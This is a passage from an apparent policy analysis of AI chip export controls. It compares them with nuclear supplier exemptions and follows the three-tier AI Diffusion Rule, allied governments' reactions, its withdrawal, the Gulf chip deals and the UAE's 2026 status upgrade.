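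Suppliers do not hand out help at random, which makes its effect harder to isolate. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), a companion study of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained who received help. A government with dangerous neighbours might want both foreign reactors and a bomb, in which case some of the apparent effect of the reactors would be due to the threat from those neighbours.

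In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2022) takes the opposite view from Fuhrmann. South Korea's experience suggests one reason Miller may be right, since Washington could withhold the American reactors that South Korea was buying. The two findings are compatible because nuclear help can raise the risk of proliferation while leaving it small. But a neighbour has to plan for the rare case, so Pakistan's planners had reason to worry if they thought India could turn its spare uranium into bombs, even if they did not think it would.

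Denial mainly delays the excluded state. American analysts had estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. After it lost the French and Canadian deals, its scientists tried enriching uranium in a laboratory and found that they could not make enough for a bomb. A new president, Chun Doo-hwan, ended the effort by 1981. Romania extracted some plutonium in 1985, seven years after ordering its hot cells, but needed foreign help to do so on an industrial scale. Its communist government fell in 1989, and the next one wanted only civilian power. In both countries, delay kept the bomb out of reach until new leaders with different priorities took over, but suppliers cannot count on such a change.

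Delay also depends on the technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a 2014 article about the gas centrifuge, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned the reliance on export controls. According to a commentary by Jenkins, Kemp asked whether it is better to restrict technology or to influence governments' reasons for wanting a bomb. If a country's own engineers can build centrifuges, denying it the technology delays it less. Gheorghe's evidence qualifies this point, since Iran and North Korea still needed a seller. Both obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan, which was outside the suppliers' group.

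### An illustrative model of a third state's choice

None of these studies works out what a state should do when its supplier exempts its rival. The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A state that buys a technology abroad and plans ten years ahead might value it at 10 units a year, or 100 over the decade. If the supplier has a probability p of cutting the state off permanently at the start of the decade, the expected value of relying on that supplier is 100 × (1 − p).

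The state could build its own version as a reserve. This costs 12 units and takes four years, and the product is worth only 6 units a year because it is inferior. The state would use it only after a cut-off, so:

gain from building = p × 6 × (10 − 4) − 12

The state could instead ask for the exemption its rival received, which would reduce the chance of a cut-off to 5 per cent. The request succeeds with probability s. It costs 3 units in concessions and diplomatic effort, whatever the answer:

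gain from asking = s × (p − 0.05) × 100 − 3

The table shows three ways the state might interpret the exemption. It can afford only one response.

| What the state concludes | Chance of a cut-off (p) | Chance that a request succeeds (s) | Gain from building | Gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's exemption | 10% | 10% | −8.4 | −2.5 | Neither |
| The exemption is a one-off | 15% | 10% | −6.6 | −2.0 | Neither |
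| The supplier is open to deals | 20% | 50% | −4.8 | +4.5 | Ask |
| The supplier has taken the rival's side | 40% | 10% | +2.4 | +0.5 | Build |

The rival gets the same exemption in each of the last three rows. Only the state's opinion of the supplier changes, and that is enough to change the best choice.

If building took seven years instead of four, the gain from building in the last row would fall from 2.4 to −4.8, and the state would do better to ask. A second foreign supplier makes leaving easier. If one offered a product worth 7 units a year after a one-year wait, also for 12 units, buying it as a reserve would be worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off passed 19 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for building at home.

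The model leaves out the rival's growing strength. If that growth raised the value of the home-built product from 6 units a year to 8, building would be worthwhile above 25 per cent. The model also assumes that the supplier tolerates hedging, but Washington's treatment of South Korea in the 1970s shows that a supplier may not.

### Four predictions for AI chips

Chips differ from nuclear material physically and legally, so researchers can use the nuclear record for ideas about what to look for, but not to predict with certainty what will happen.

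**An exemption for a regional rival should alarm a third state more than one for a distant ally.** Verdier's results suggest this, since local rivalries made countries slower to give up the nuclear option. The UAE renounced uranium enrichment in 2009 despite India's waiver, but according to Gheorghe, it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise after the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with an enrichment programme. Saudi Arabia has also tied its nuclear restraint to what Iran does. If the same holds for chips, Gulf governments should react more strongly to one another's privileges than to Japan's. Equal protest over both would count against this prediction, as would a reaction limited to speeches.

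**Exemptions by name are likely to invite bargaining.** A named exemption sets no criteria for other governments to meet, but it shows them that the supplier makes deals. Hibbs reports that Washington first considered asking the nuclear suppliers to set criteria for India. The United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell India reactors, then insisted on an exception for India alone. Pakistan sought equal treatment from the start. After a named exemption for chips, other governments can be expected to offer investment or political concessions in return for special terms of their own. Governments also bargain over what the criteria should be, so the prediction is only that named exemptions lead to more bargaining. If governments sought special terms just as often under published criteria, the form of the exemption would not matter much.

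**Competition among suppliers should weaken the conditions of sale.** Russia's supply of fuel to the Indian power station at Tarapur is an example beyond those in Gheorghe's study. Russia used a safety exception to send fuel in 2001, but almost every other member of the suppliers' group thought this broke the rules, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004. When it invoked the same exception in 2006, after the United States had announced its own plans for nuclear trade with India, few members objected. American conditions on chips should likewise loosen as Chinese alternatives improve, starting with the buyers that China could realistically supply. If the conditions loosen before any such alternative exists, the cause must be something else, such as lobbying by American chipmakers or a change of president.

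**Denial should delay a capability most where domestic production is slow, whether or not the excluded country accepts the rule.** A country with no chip industry should mostly keep buying what it can and asking for better terms. One that already has designers, factories and engineers has more reason to build its own chips. The prediction would be weakened if a country starting from almost nothing still committed serious money to its own chips after a refusal, unless its main aim was jobs or prestige.

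## October 2022 to May 2025: the three-tier chip rule and the states in the middle

American controls on AI chips began with China. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the most advanced chips and some chipmaking machines to China. It had concluded that the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, plan operations and watch citizens. A year later BIS extended the chip requirement to the other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company. It did so partly because American officials suspected that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies.

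The Emirati AI company G42 got such a licence for Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to give up its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), American officials considered the deal an achievement but thought the process far too cumbersome to repeat country by country, and they wanted standard terms.

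### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and the public could comment until the same date. The rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export chips in the top control category to any destination, including Britain and Japan. Its exceptions exempted most buyers and sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

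| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, and no licence for local companies that certify how they will use the chips |
| Second | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | Licences up to a national cap, and larger amounts for approved companies |
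| Third | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Presumption of denial, as before |

Press reports usually put about 120 countries in the middle tier, but the number was higher. The law firm Perkins Coie listed 22 embargoed countries. The United Nations has 193 members, and 153 remain after subtracting the embargoed countries, the first tier and the United States.

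BIS said it chose the first-tier countries because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. But it published no criteria by which other countries could qualify, and it did not explain why it had excluded particular countries. The tiers did not follow the existing American lists either. BIS put India, Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier although they were in the favoured group A:5, and put Taiwan in the first tier although it was in the less favoured A:6.

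Eligibility for the first-tier exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located. The German branch of a Polish company could not use the exception, while a German company could if it certified that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

### How a middle-tier country could buy chips

The rule left buyers in the middle tier several routes:

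- Small orders: any one buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap.
- Ordinary licences: BIS would presume approval until the country had received a total TPP of 790 million, a cap that covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse.
- A government agreement: BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips.
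- National validated end users: a company that met American security standards could build up a much larger stock in each country, outside the national cap. The limit rose every quarter, from a TPP of 633 million in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027.
- Universal validated end users: a company from the United States or the first tier could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world.

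A company with universal approval could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

The scheme combined all four ways of framing an exemption. BIS named the favoured countries, set quantity limits for the rest, approved individual companies and published the security criteria they had to meet. Companies in the middle tier could therefore see how to qualify, but their governments had no clear way to move their countries into the first tier.

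BIS set the limits for nationally validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It was therefore trying to keep middle-tier countries roughly a generation behind in training AI, though not in using it. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no model had reached when the rule came out. Customers abroad could use American models over the internet without any new restriction.

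### What Poland and India could have obtained

Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives the equivalent number of H100s. The White House (2025) gave similar round numbers when it announced the rule.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
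| One nationally validated company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, mainly in universities and research centres, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by PISM, a Warsaw foreign policy institute. Ten universities using the small-order exemption could have bought 17,000 more in a year. Ordinary licences would have allowed another 49,900 by the end of 2027. Even without small orders, Poland could have reached about 440,000 chips, 88 times what it had, if one Polish company had also won validated status and an American cloud company had placed 7 per cent of its million H100s there.

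India's public plans also fell well under the cap. The government's IndiaAI Mission aimed to install 10,000 to 18,000 chips nationwide. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) calculated that a single validated Indian company could in theory build a cluster three times the size of Colossus, the giant training site of Elon Musk's xAI.

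Private plans in India were much larger. Outlook Business warned that the rule might hurt a one-gigawatt data centre that the conglomerate Reliance planned with Nvidia in Gujarat. Even with validated status, Reliance could have imported at most 320,000 H100s by 2027. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so these would have used about 450 megawatts, less than half of the site's capacity.

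The cap measured computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that India's cap of 50,000 chips would shrink to roughly 17,000 of the next generation. Those would do about the same amount of work, but the cap was fixed for three years while demand for computing power was growing quickly, and the executive expected India to reach it soon.

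### Complaints about rank

The European Commission protested on 13 January, the day the White House announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* describes the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The rule had put ten EU members in the first tier and the other 17 in the second: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004.

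The split was awkward for the EU, which has a single market. A Czech company buying chips for its branch in Germany would have needed a licence, while its German competitor would not. Members of the European Parliament raised this in an oral question for a debate on 11 February. They also complained that the tiers endangered the EU's common approach to AI (European Parliament, *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. By a simple count, 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier.

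Poland reacted most angrily, though the limits hardly affected it in the short run. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said on 15 January that the country was using less than 10 per cent of its allowance and that the cap would not halt Polish AI that year or the next. On the same day his superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible". PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) quotes him as saying that Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was not among the countries the United States trusted most. The founder of one Polish AI company thought the decision might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

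Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), which collects several of these remarks, attributes much of the anger to poor communication. Poland was buying American F-35 fighter jets, so its leaders had reason to think Washington trusted them with sensitive technology. BIS had not consulted Poland's digital ministry. Standerski later said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for the ranking, according to a news report carried by Froggyweb.

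According to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025), Standerski also objected to the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions, which he considered detached from established trade rules. This complaint concerns the list's legitimacy rather than Poland's tier, because it would apply to any list drawn up in the same way. But Poland mostly asked for better treatment under the list. Gawkowski wanted the same terms for all EU countries and raised the matter with Vice-President JD Vance in Paris in February. By March, Standerski thought there was a "big chance" of promotion to the first tier.

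Swiss officials were just as puzzled. Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland's access to AI chips* pointed out that the American document gave reasons for trusting the 18 countries but none for leaving out Switzerland. Digitec reported that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, criticised the lack of transparency in an interview in late January and wondered whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow down Swiss development. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* quoted his warning that the restriction would be an "own goal" for the United States, since Swiss universities used the chips for research that benefited Americans. In April the Swiss government confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, a Washington law and lobbying firm, to help it win full access.

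Nuclear history suggested that exempting some countries by name would lead other governments to bargain for their own exemptions, and Poland, Switzerland and Israel all did so within three months. These cases are only weak evidence that naming countries caused the bargaining. Governments would probably have lobbied against a rule with published criteria too, because a new president had just taken office and BIS was still accepting comments.

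### Complaints about quantity

Governments in Asia spoke more about computing power than about status. On 16 January, Indian officials said only that they were evaluating the impact, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). By April, the Carnegie Endowment found that the predominant view in India was that the rule would stop American companies from building large data centres there and would hamper the development of Indian models. Building those data centres and developing Indian models were both goals of a technology partnership that the two governments had just agreed. The 7 per cent limit was a particular grievance because it applied equally to India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and to the smallest country in the middle tier.

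Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, complained in Digital Terminal that the old licensing regime had returned. India had expected to be past it. The United States had led the campaign for India's nuclear exemption in 2008 and moved the country into country group A:5 in 2018, but neither decision protected India when BIS drew up a new list for AI chips.

Malaysia had more at stake than Poland, since it had attracted 114.7 billion ringgit of investment in data centres, but its ministers were calmer. On 16 January the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said that existing data centres would not suffer and that the government would wait and see, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025). On 19 February he acknowledged that the limits would make it harder to develop AI data centres. He also spoke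 of opening new markets for Malaysian semiconductors in South-East Asia, the Middle East and South America, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US restrictions on AI chip exports to affect data centre development* (2025). New markets would diversify Malaysia's customers but would not provide another source of AI chips. The trade ministry even suggested that restrictions might encourage local technology, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology If US AI Chip Export Restrictions Are*.

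Malaysia had good reason to respond mildly to its ranking even if it thought the rule unfair, because it was under suspicion from the United States. In March the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips because it suspected that some were going on to China. Zafrul set up a task force to tighten regulations, Fortune (2025) reported.

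Many observers were surprised that the rule put Singapore in the middle tier, since the country was a close American partner and a major buyer of chips. Its government appears to have made no protest comparable to Poland's.

### Israel and the question of security

Israeli officials made the clearest security complaint. Elad Dvir, the head of AI at the defence ministry, told a parliamentary committee that most of the restrictions would fall on the defence industries and that Israel was moving away from "defense independence". Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reported that the ministry was speeding up its purchases before the rule took effect. Ynet's *Left out of the future* quoted a warning from the committee's chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, that the limits could damage the country's economic and security standing.

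Israel's early purchases are stronger evidence than the speeches, because they show a state changing its behaviour in response to its tier. Israel was buying more American chips while it still could, rather than trying to move away from American supply.

Israel also complained about quantity and delay. Tom's Hardware's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license to buy U.S* noted that Israeli buyers might need an American licence for Gaudi 3 processors, which Intel had developed in Israel. But Globes expected most Israeli companies to stay below the small-order limit. It linked Israel's ranking to the country's failure to pass rules against technology leaking to China, which the United States had wanted since 2021. If that was the reason, the United States had an unpublished criterion that Israel could have met. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the restrictions with the commerce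 secretary, Howard Lutnick, in February and said afterwards that the Americans planned to remove them.

None of these complaints resembled Pakistan's fear that an exemption would strengthen its main enemy. Israel, for example, feared depending on its supplier. This may be because the rule rarely put rivals in different tiers. India and Pakistan were both in the middle tier, as were Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Where the rule did favour one side of a conflict, as with Taiwan and South Korea, the other side was already under an American embargo. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how a third state would react if only its neighbour got better access to chips.

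### The case for the rule and the case against

BIS argued that training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of chips, which governments can restrict, and that every export, even to an ally, carries some risk of theft or diversion. It therefore wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few trusted countries while letting most ordinary trade continue. Large buyers elsewhere would have to protect their data centres to American standards and keep track of their chips.

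The rule's supporters also wanted leverage. G42 had cut its ties with Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and the supporters hoped a standing offer would persuade others to do the same without months of talks. American cloud companies would run much of the computing power abroad and decide who could rent it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended the approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a former adviser to President Trump. The House committee on competition with China had urged the administration to go ahead with the rule.

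Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach", and Oracle predicted that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Both companies stood to lose sales. Microsoft, which was better placed to win universal approval, asked the Trump administration not to apply the restrictions to a group of American allies. Polish industry experts also warned that the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025).

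Much of this dispute depended on whether China had chips to sell, and American officials thought it did not. Huawei appeared to have built no data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones for its own use. When the United States refused to sell armed drones to Gulf states in the 2010s, China could deliver its own almost at once. In January 2025 a middle-tier country that wanted tens of thousands of advanced chips had no such alternative, so the critics were predicting what such countries would do later. The officials' argument would also weaken over time, because American leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

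The Carnegie Endowment saw another drawback that did not depend on China. Other countries might see the security conditions as a way to coerce them into adopting American values, or to entrench American technology companies. The location limits gave some support to the second view. Requiring American companies to keep half of their computing power at home does little to stop chips from leaking to China through a data centre in Poland, and BIS justified the requirement partly by the need to preserve American leadership in AI.

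### Keeping the tiers but changing their members

By early May the Trump administration was preparing to drop the rule. On 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued for keeping a tiered system but changing which countries belonged to each tier. It proposed moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the first tier, because they posed little risk of smuggling and their exclusion was seriously harming US diplomacy. India would have stayed in the middle tier with a larger cap.

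It also proposed abolishing the 7 per cent limit, which added little security beyond the 25 per cent limit and the rules for protecting data centres. It proposed cutting the small-order exemption from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and order the maximum through each. Thirty such companies could have obtained 51,000 chips in a year, more than the three-year national cap. But the proposed limit would have doubled every year for three years to keep up with better chips, reaching 2,400 H100s, above the level that the Carnegie Endowment considered too high.

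The plan also included a clearer path into the first tier. The United States would tell governments that they could be promoted, which the rule had not mentioned, but to keep its bargaining power, it would not have to publish the reforms it wanted. This would have improved on a closed list, but a country such as Malaysia would still have had to make offers without knowing whether its export controls were already good enough.

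The strongest part of the argument for the rule was its case against the alternatives. If the United States repealed the rule, smugglers could keep moving from one uncontrolled country to the next, as they had moved to South-East Asia after the 2023 controls. If it negotiated with each country separately, it would need dozens of agreements and would have to decide thousands of licence applications, and four government departments could object to each application. The Biden administration had needed months for the G42 deal alone and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE.

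### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026.

The administration considered the rule too burdensome to enforce and harmful to relations with second-tier countries, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. The second reason matched what Poland and Switzerland had been saying since January, but their protests may not have decided the matter. Nvidia and Oracle had also lobbied intensely for repeal, and the Carnegie Endowment thought pressure from American companies weighed heavily on officials.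 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praised the change in Israel National News, saying it would help Israel remain a key economic partner.

The withdrawal helped some middle-tier states more than others. Poland, India, Israel, Switzerland and Malaysia could buy chips without a licence or a cap, as they had before January. Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licences under the 2023 controls, and lost the small-order exemption and the presumption of approval that the rule would have given them.

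## May 2025 to July 2026: exemptions by negotiation, and the UAE's new status

BIS dropped the three-tier rule in the same week that President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. During the trip, the administration announced a series of large chip deals. Each Gulf state now had to learn its terms from American negotiators instead of a published table. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, officials had not yet disclosed crucial details and had perhaps not yet decided them.

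### The Gulf agreements and the first licences

The UAE's agreement is the better documented. The two governments planned a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The first gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100 chips at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, 14 times as many as the withdrawn rule would have let the whole country buy under ordinary licences by the end of 2027.

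Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, signed agreements with several American firms, including one with Amazon for a $5 billion "AI Zone", as *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reported. While Trump was still in Abu Dhabi, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that the United States had considerable leverage over AI, and that the deals should be judged by whether Trump had used it to reduce the risks.

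The United States did not approve the chip exports until October 2025, when it cleared several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, the first such approval since Trump returned to office. investingLive's *US approves Nvidia AI chip sales to UAE in first deal* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg story, cites an American official who said the UAE had first committed to invest a similar amount in the United States.

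The next approval covered both countries. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Emirati company G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips at the time, if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) dates the announcement to 19 November. The Saudi crown prince visited Washington that week, and the kingdom raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Afshin Molavi, a Johns Hopkins scholar quoted in The American Bazaar, acknowledged that the kingdom might never reach that sum but thought both sides now had "skin in the game".

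The quantities were broadly consistent with the Biden rule. Nvidia rates the processor in a GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Counting each processor once, 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion. This is more than two and a half times the old three-year cap for a middle-tier country, but about half of what a single validated company could have built up there by the end of 2026.

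The procedure changed more than the numbers did. Under the Biden rule, a company could read the security standards and apply. In November 2025, a government that wanted the same terms as Humain knew that its neighbours had pledged very large sums, but not which security measures they had agreed to. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, asked BIS to clarify which requirements Saudi and Emirati firms had to meet.

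### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration in which the United States and its partners pledge to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. It had 24 members by June 2026. The declaration has no common control list, as a supplier regime for AI would, and it gives members neither a licence exception nor a promise of chips.

Qatar and the UAE both joined Pax Silica in January 2026, but the UAE still needed licences for advanced chips until July. Qatar still needed them in August, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to list it as a country of chemical, biological and missile concern. BIS did not mention Pax Silica among its reasons for upgrading the UAE. Membership may help a government get a hearing in Washington, and some members probably joined partly for that reason, but the country groups and the approvals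 attached to them determine who needs a licence.

### H200 chips for China

The administration also came to terms with China, the main target of the controls. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). On 15 January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it would review such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

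According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS gave, comes to about 20,900 on AMD's published speeds. BIS therefore seems to have drawn the line just above two products already on sale. The exporter must also certify that:

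- sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- making the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

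The first three conditions protect American customers more than national security. The government also wanted money, and Trump wrote that 25 per cent would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The rule left Chinese companies facing stricter licensing in third countries than in China. It covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. BIS would consider selling an H200 to a company in Shenzhen but would normally refuse to sell the same chip to that company's data centre in Malaysia. This arguably weakened the case for Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments, as Washington had requested the year before, although the limits on volume and performance still gave smugglers a market.

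Trump had already made a smaller concession in August 2025, when he let chipmakers sell less advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, found that observers in the region took the decision as a sign of a "more accommodating and transactional environment". That view of the United States would encourage a government to offer it a deal.

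Many in Congress disliked the sales. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill to tighten controls on advanced chips and give Congress more oversight, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks opposed the bill, endorsing a post that said it would handicap the president. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, officially confirmed for the first time that H200s had begun shipping to China, Legis1 reported.

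### The worldwide licence that Washington drafted and withdrew

The administration briefly considered a general rule of its own. In March 2026 Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule requiring US permission for virtually all AI chip exports worldwide. The Biden rule had started from the same requirement, but it sorted buyers mainly by country, while the draft sorted them by order size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. The draft also demanded investment in the United States in return for the largest orders. The administration withdrew it before it became a rule.

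Few countries would have come near the upper threshold of 200,000 GB300s. Poland's roughly 5,000 chips were far below it, but Reliance's planned one-gigawatt site in India could have passed it, since 200,000 GB300s need only around 400 megawatts.

Third states had reasons both to like and to dislike the idea. A published scale would have let every government see what Washington wanted, and no ally would have had to ask why its neighbour ranked higher. But a rule that applied equally to everyone could still have favoured the Gulf, because a country of modest means can improve its customs inspections far more easily than it can find billions of dollars to invest in American data centres.

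On 10 July BIS put a rule for a single country into force. Four days later, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Biden rule, according to Morgan Lewis.

### What the UAE left and what it joined

According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, on 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from D:3 and D:4, the chemical, biological and missile lists, and added it to A:5, the most favoured group. The UAE stayed in group B.

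The UAE's removal from the D lists made more licence exceptions available. Until July, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS also lifted restrictions on American help for the UAE's missile and drone programmes, a large change from the 2010s, when Washington refused to sell the country armed drones. Squire Patton Boggs noticed that Emirati government bodies now also appear to be eligible for an exception covering intrusion software and surveillance tools, an effect BIS did not advertise.

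Joining A:5 gave the UAE access to Strategic Trade Authorization, the broad exception that India gained in 2018. The exception covers some military goods, commercial satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and civil nuclear power. Any suitable buyer in most A:5 countries can receive goods under it, but BIS must first approve recipients in the UAE by name.

According to Breaking Defense's *‘Easier access’* (2026), the rule did not revive the UAE's stalled purchase of F-35 fighters or settle its request for MQ-9 drones, because the State Department licenses the heavier weapons separately. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that many space-related goods also still need State Department permission.

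### Why most Emirati buyers still need a licence for chips

Some news reports gave the impression that AI chips could now be exported to the UAE without restriction. *US eases export controls on UAE*, an agency story carried by The News, described the United States as "removing barriers" to sales of advanced chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported more precisely that only the government and approved companies would benefit.

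The mistake is understandable, because moving from D:4 to A:5 would normally have freed the UAE from the licence requirement for the most powerful chips, which BIS was enforcing by country group. BIS prevented this by announcing that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE and, for the weaker category of data-centre chips, by naming the country in the regulation. It then exempted the buyers on a new list.

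| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
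| All other companies, universities and state-owned corporations | Licence needed | No |

The company that takes delivery of a shipment and every end user must be on the list. Contractors and recipients of government grants do not count as part of the government. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) warns exporters not to assume that a state-linked company qualifies. The general bans on dangerous uses and prohibited users still apply to those on the list.

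For the listed buyers, though, the exemption is very generous. BIS set no cap on how many chips they may buy (Eastland and King, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, Bloomberg). BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or they "become U.S. companies", a phrase BIS did not define. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

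Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS did not specify what an application should contain. The defence and energy departments, which usually help to review export licences, have no stated role.

### The reasons BIS gave

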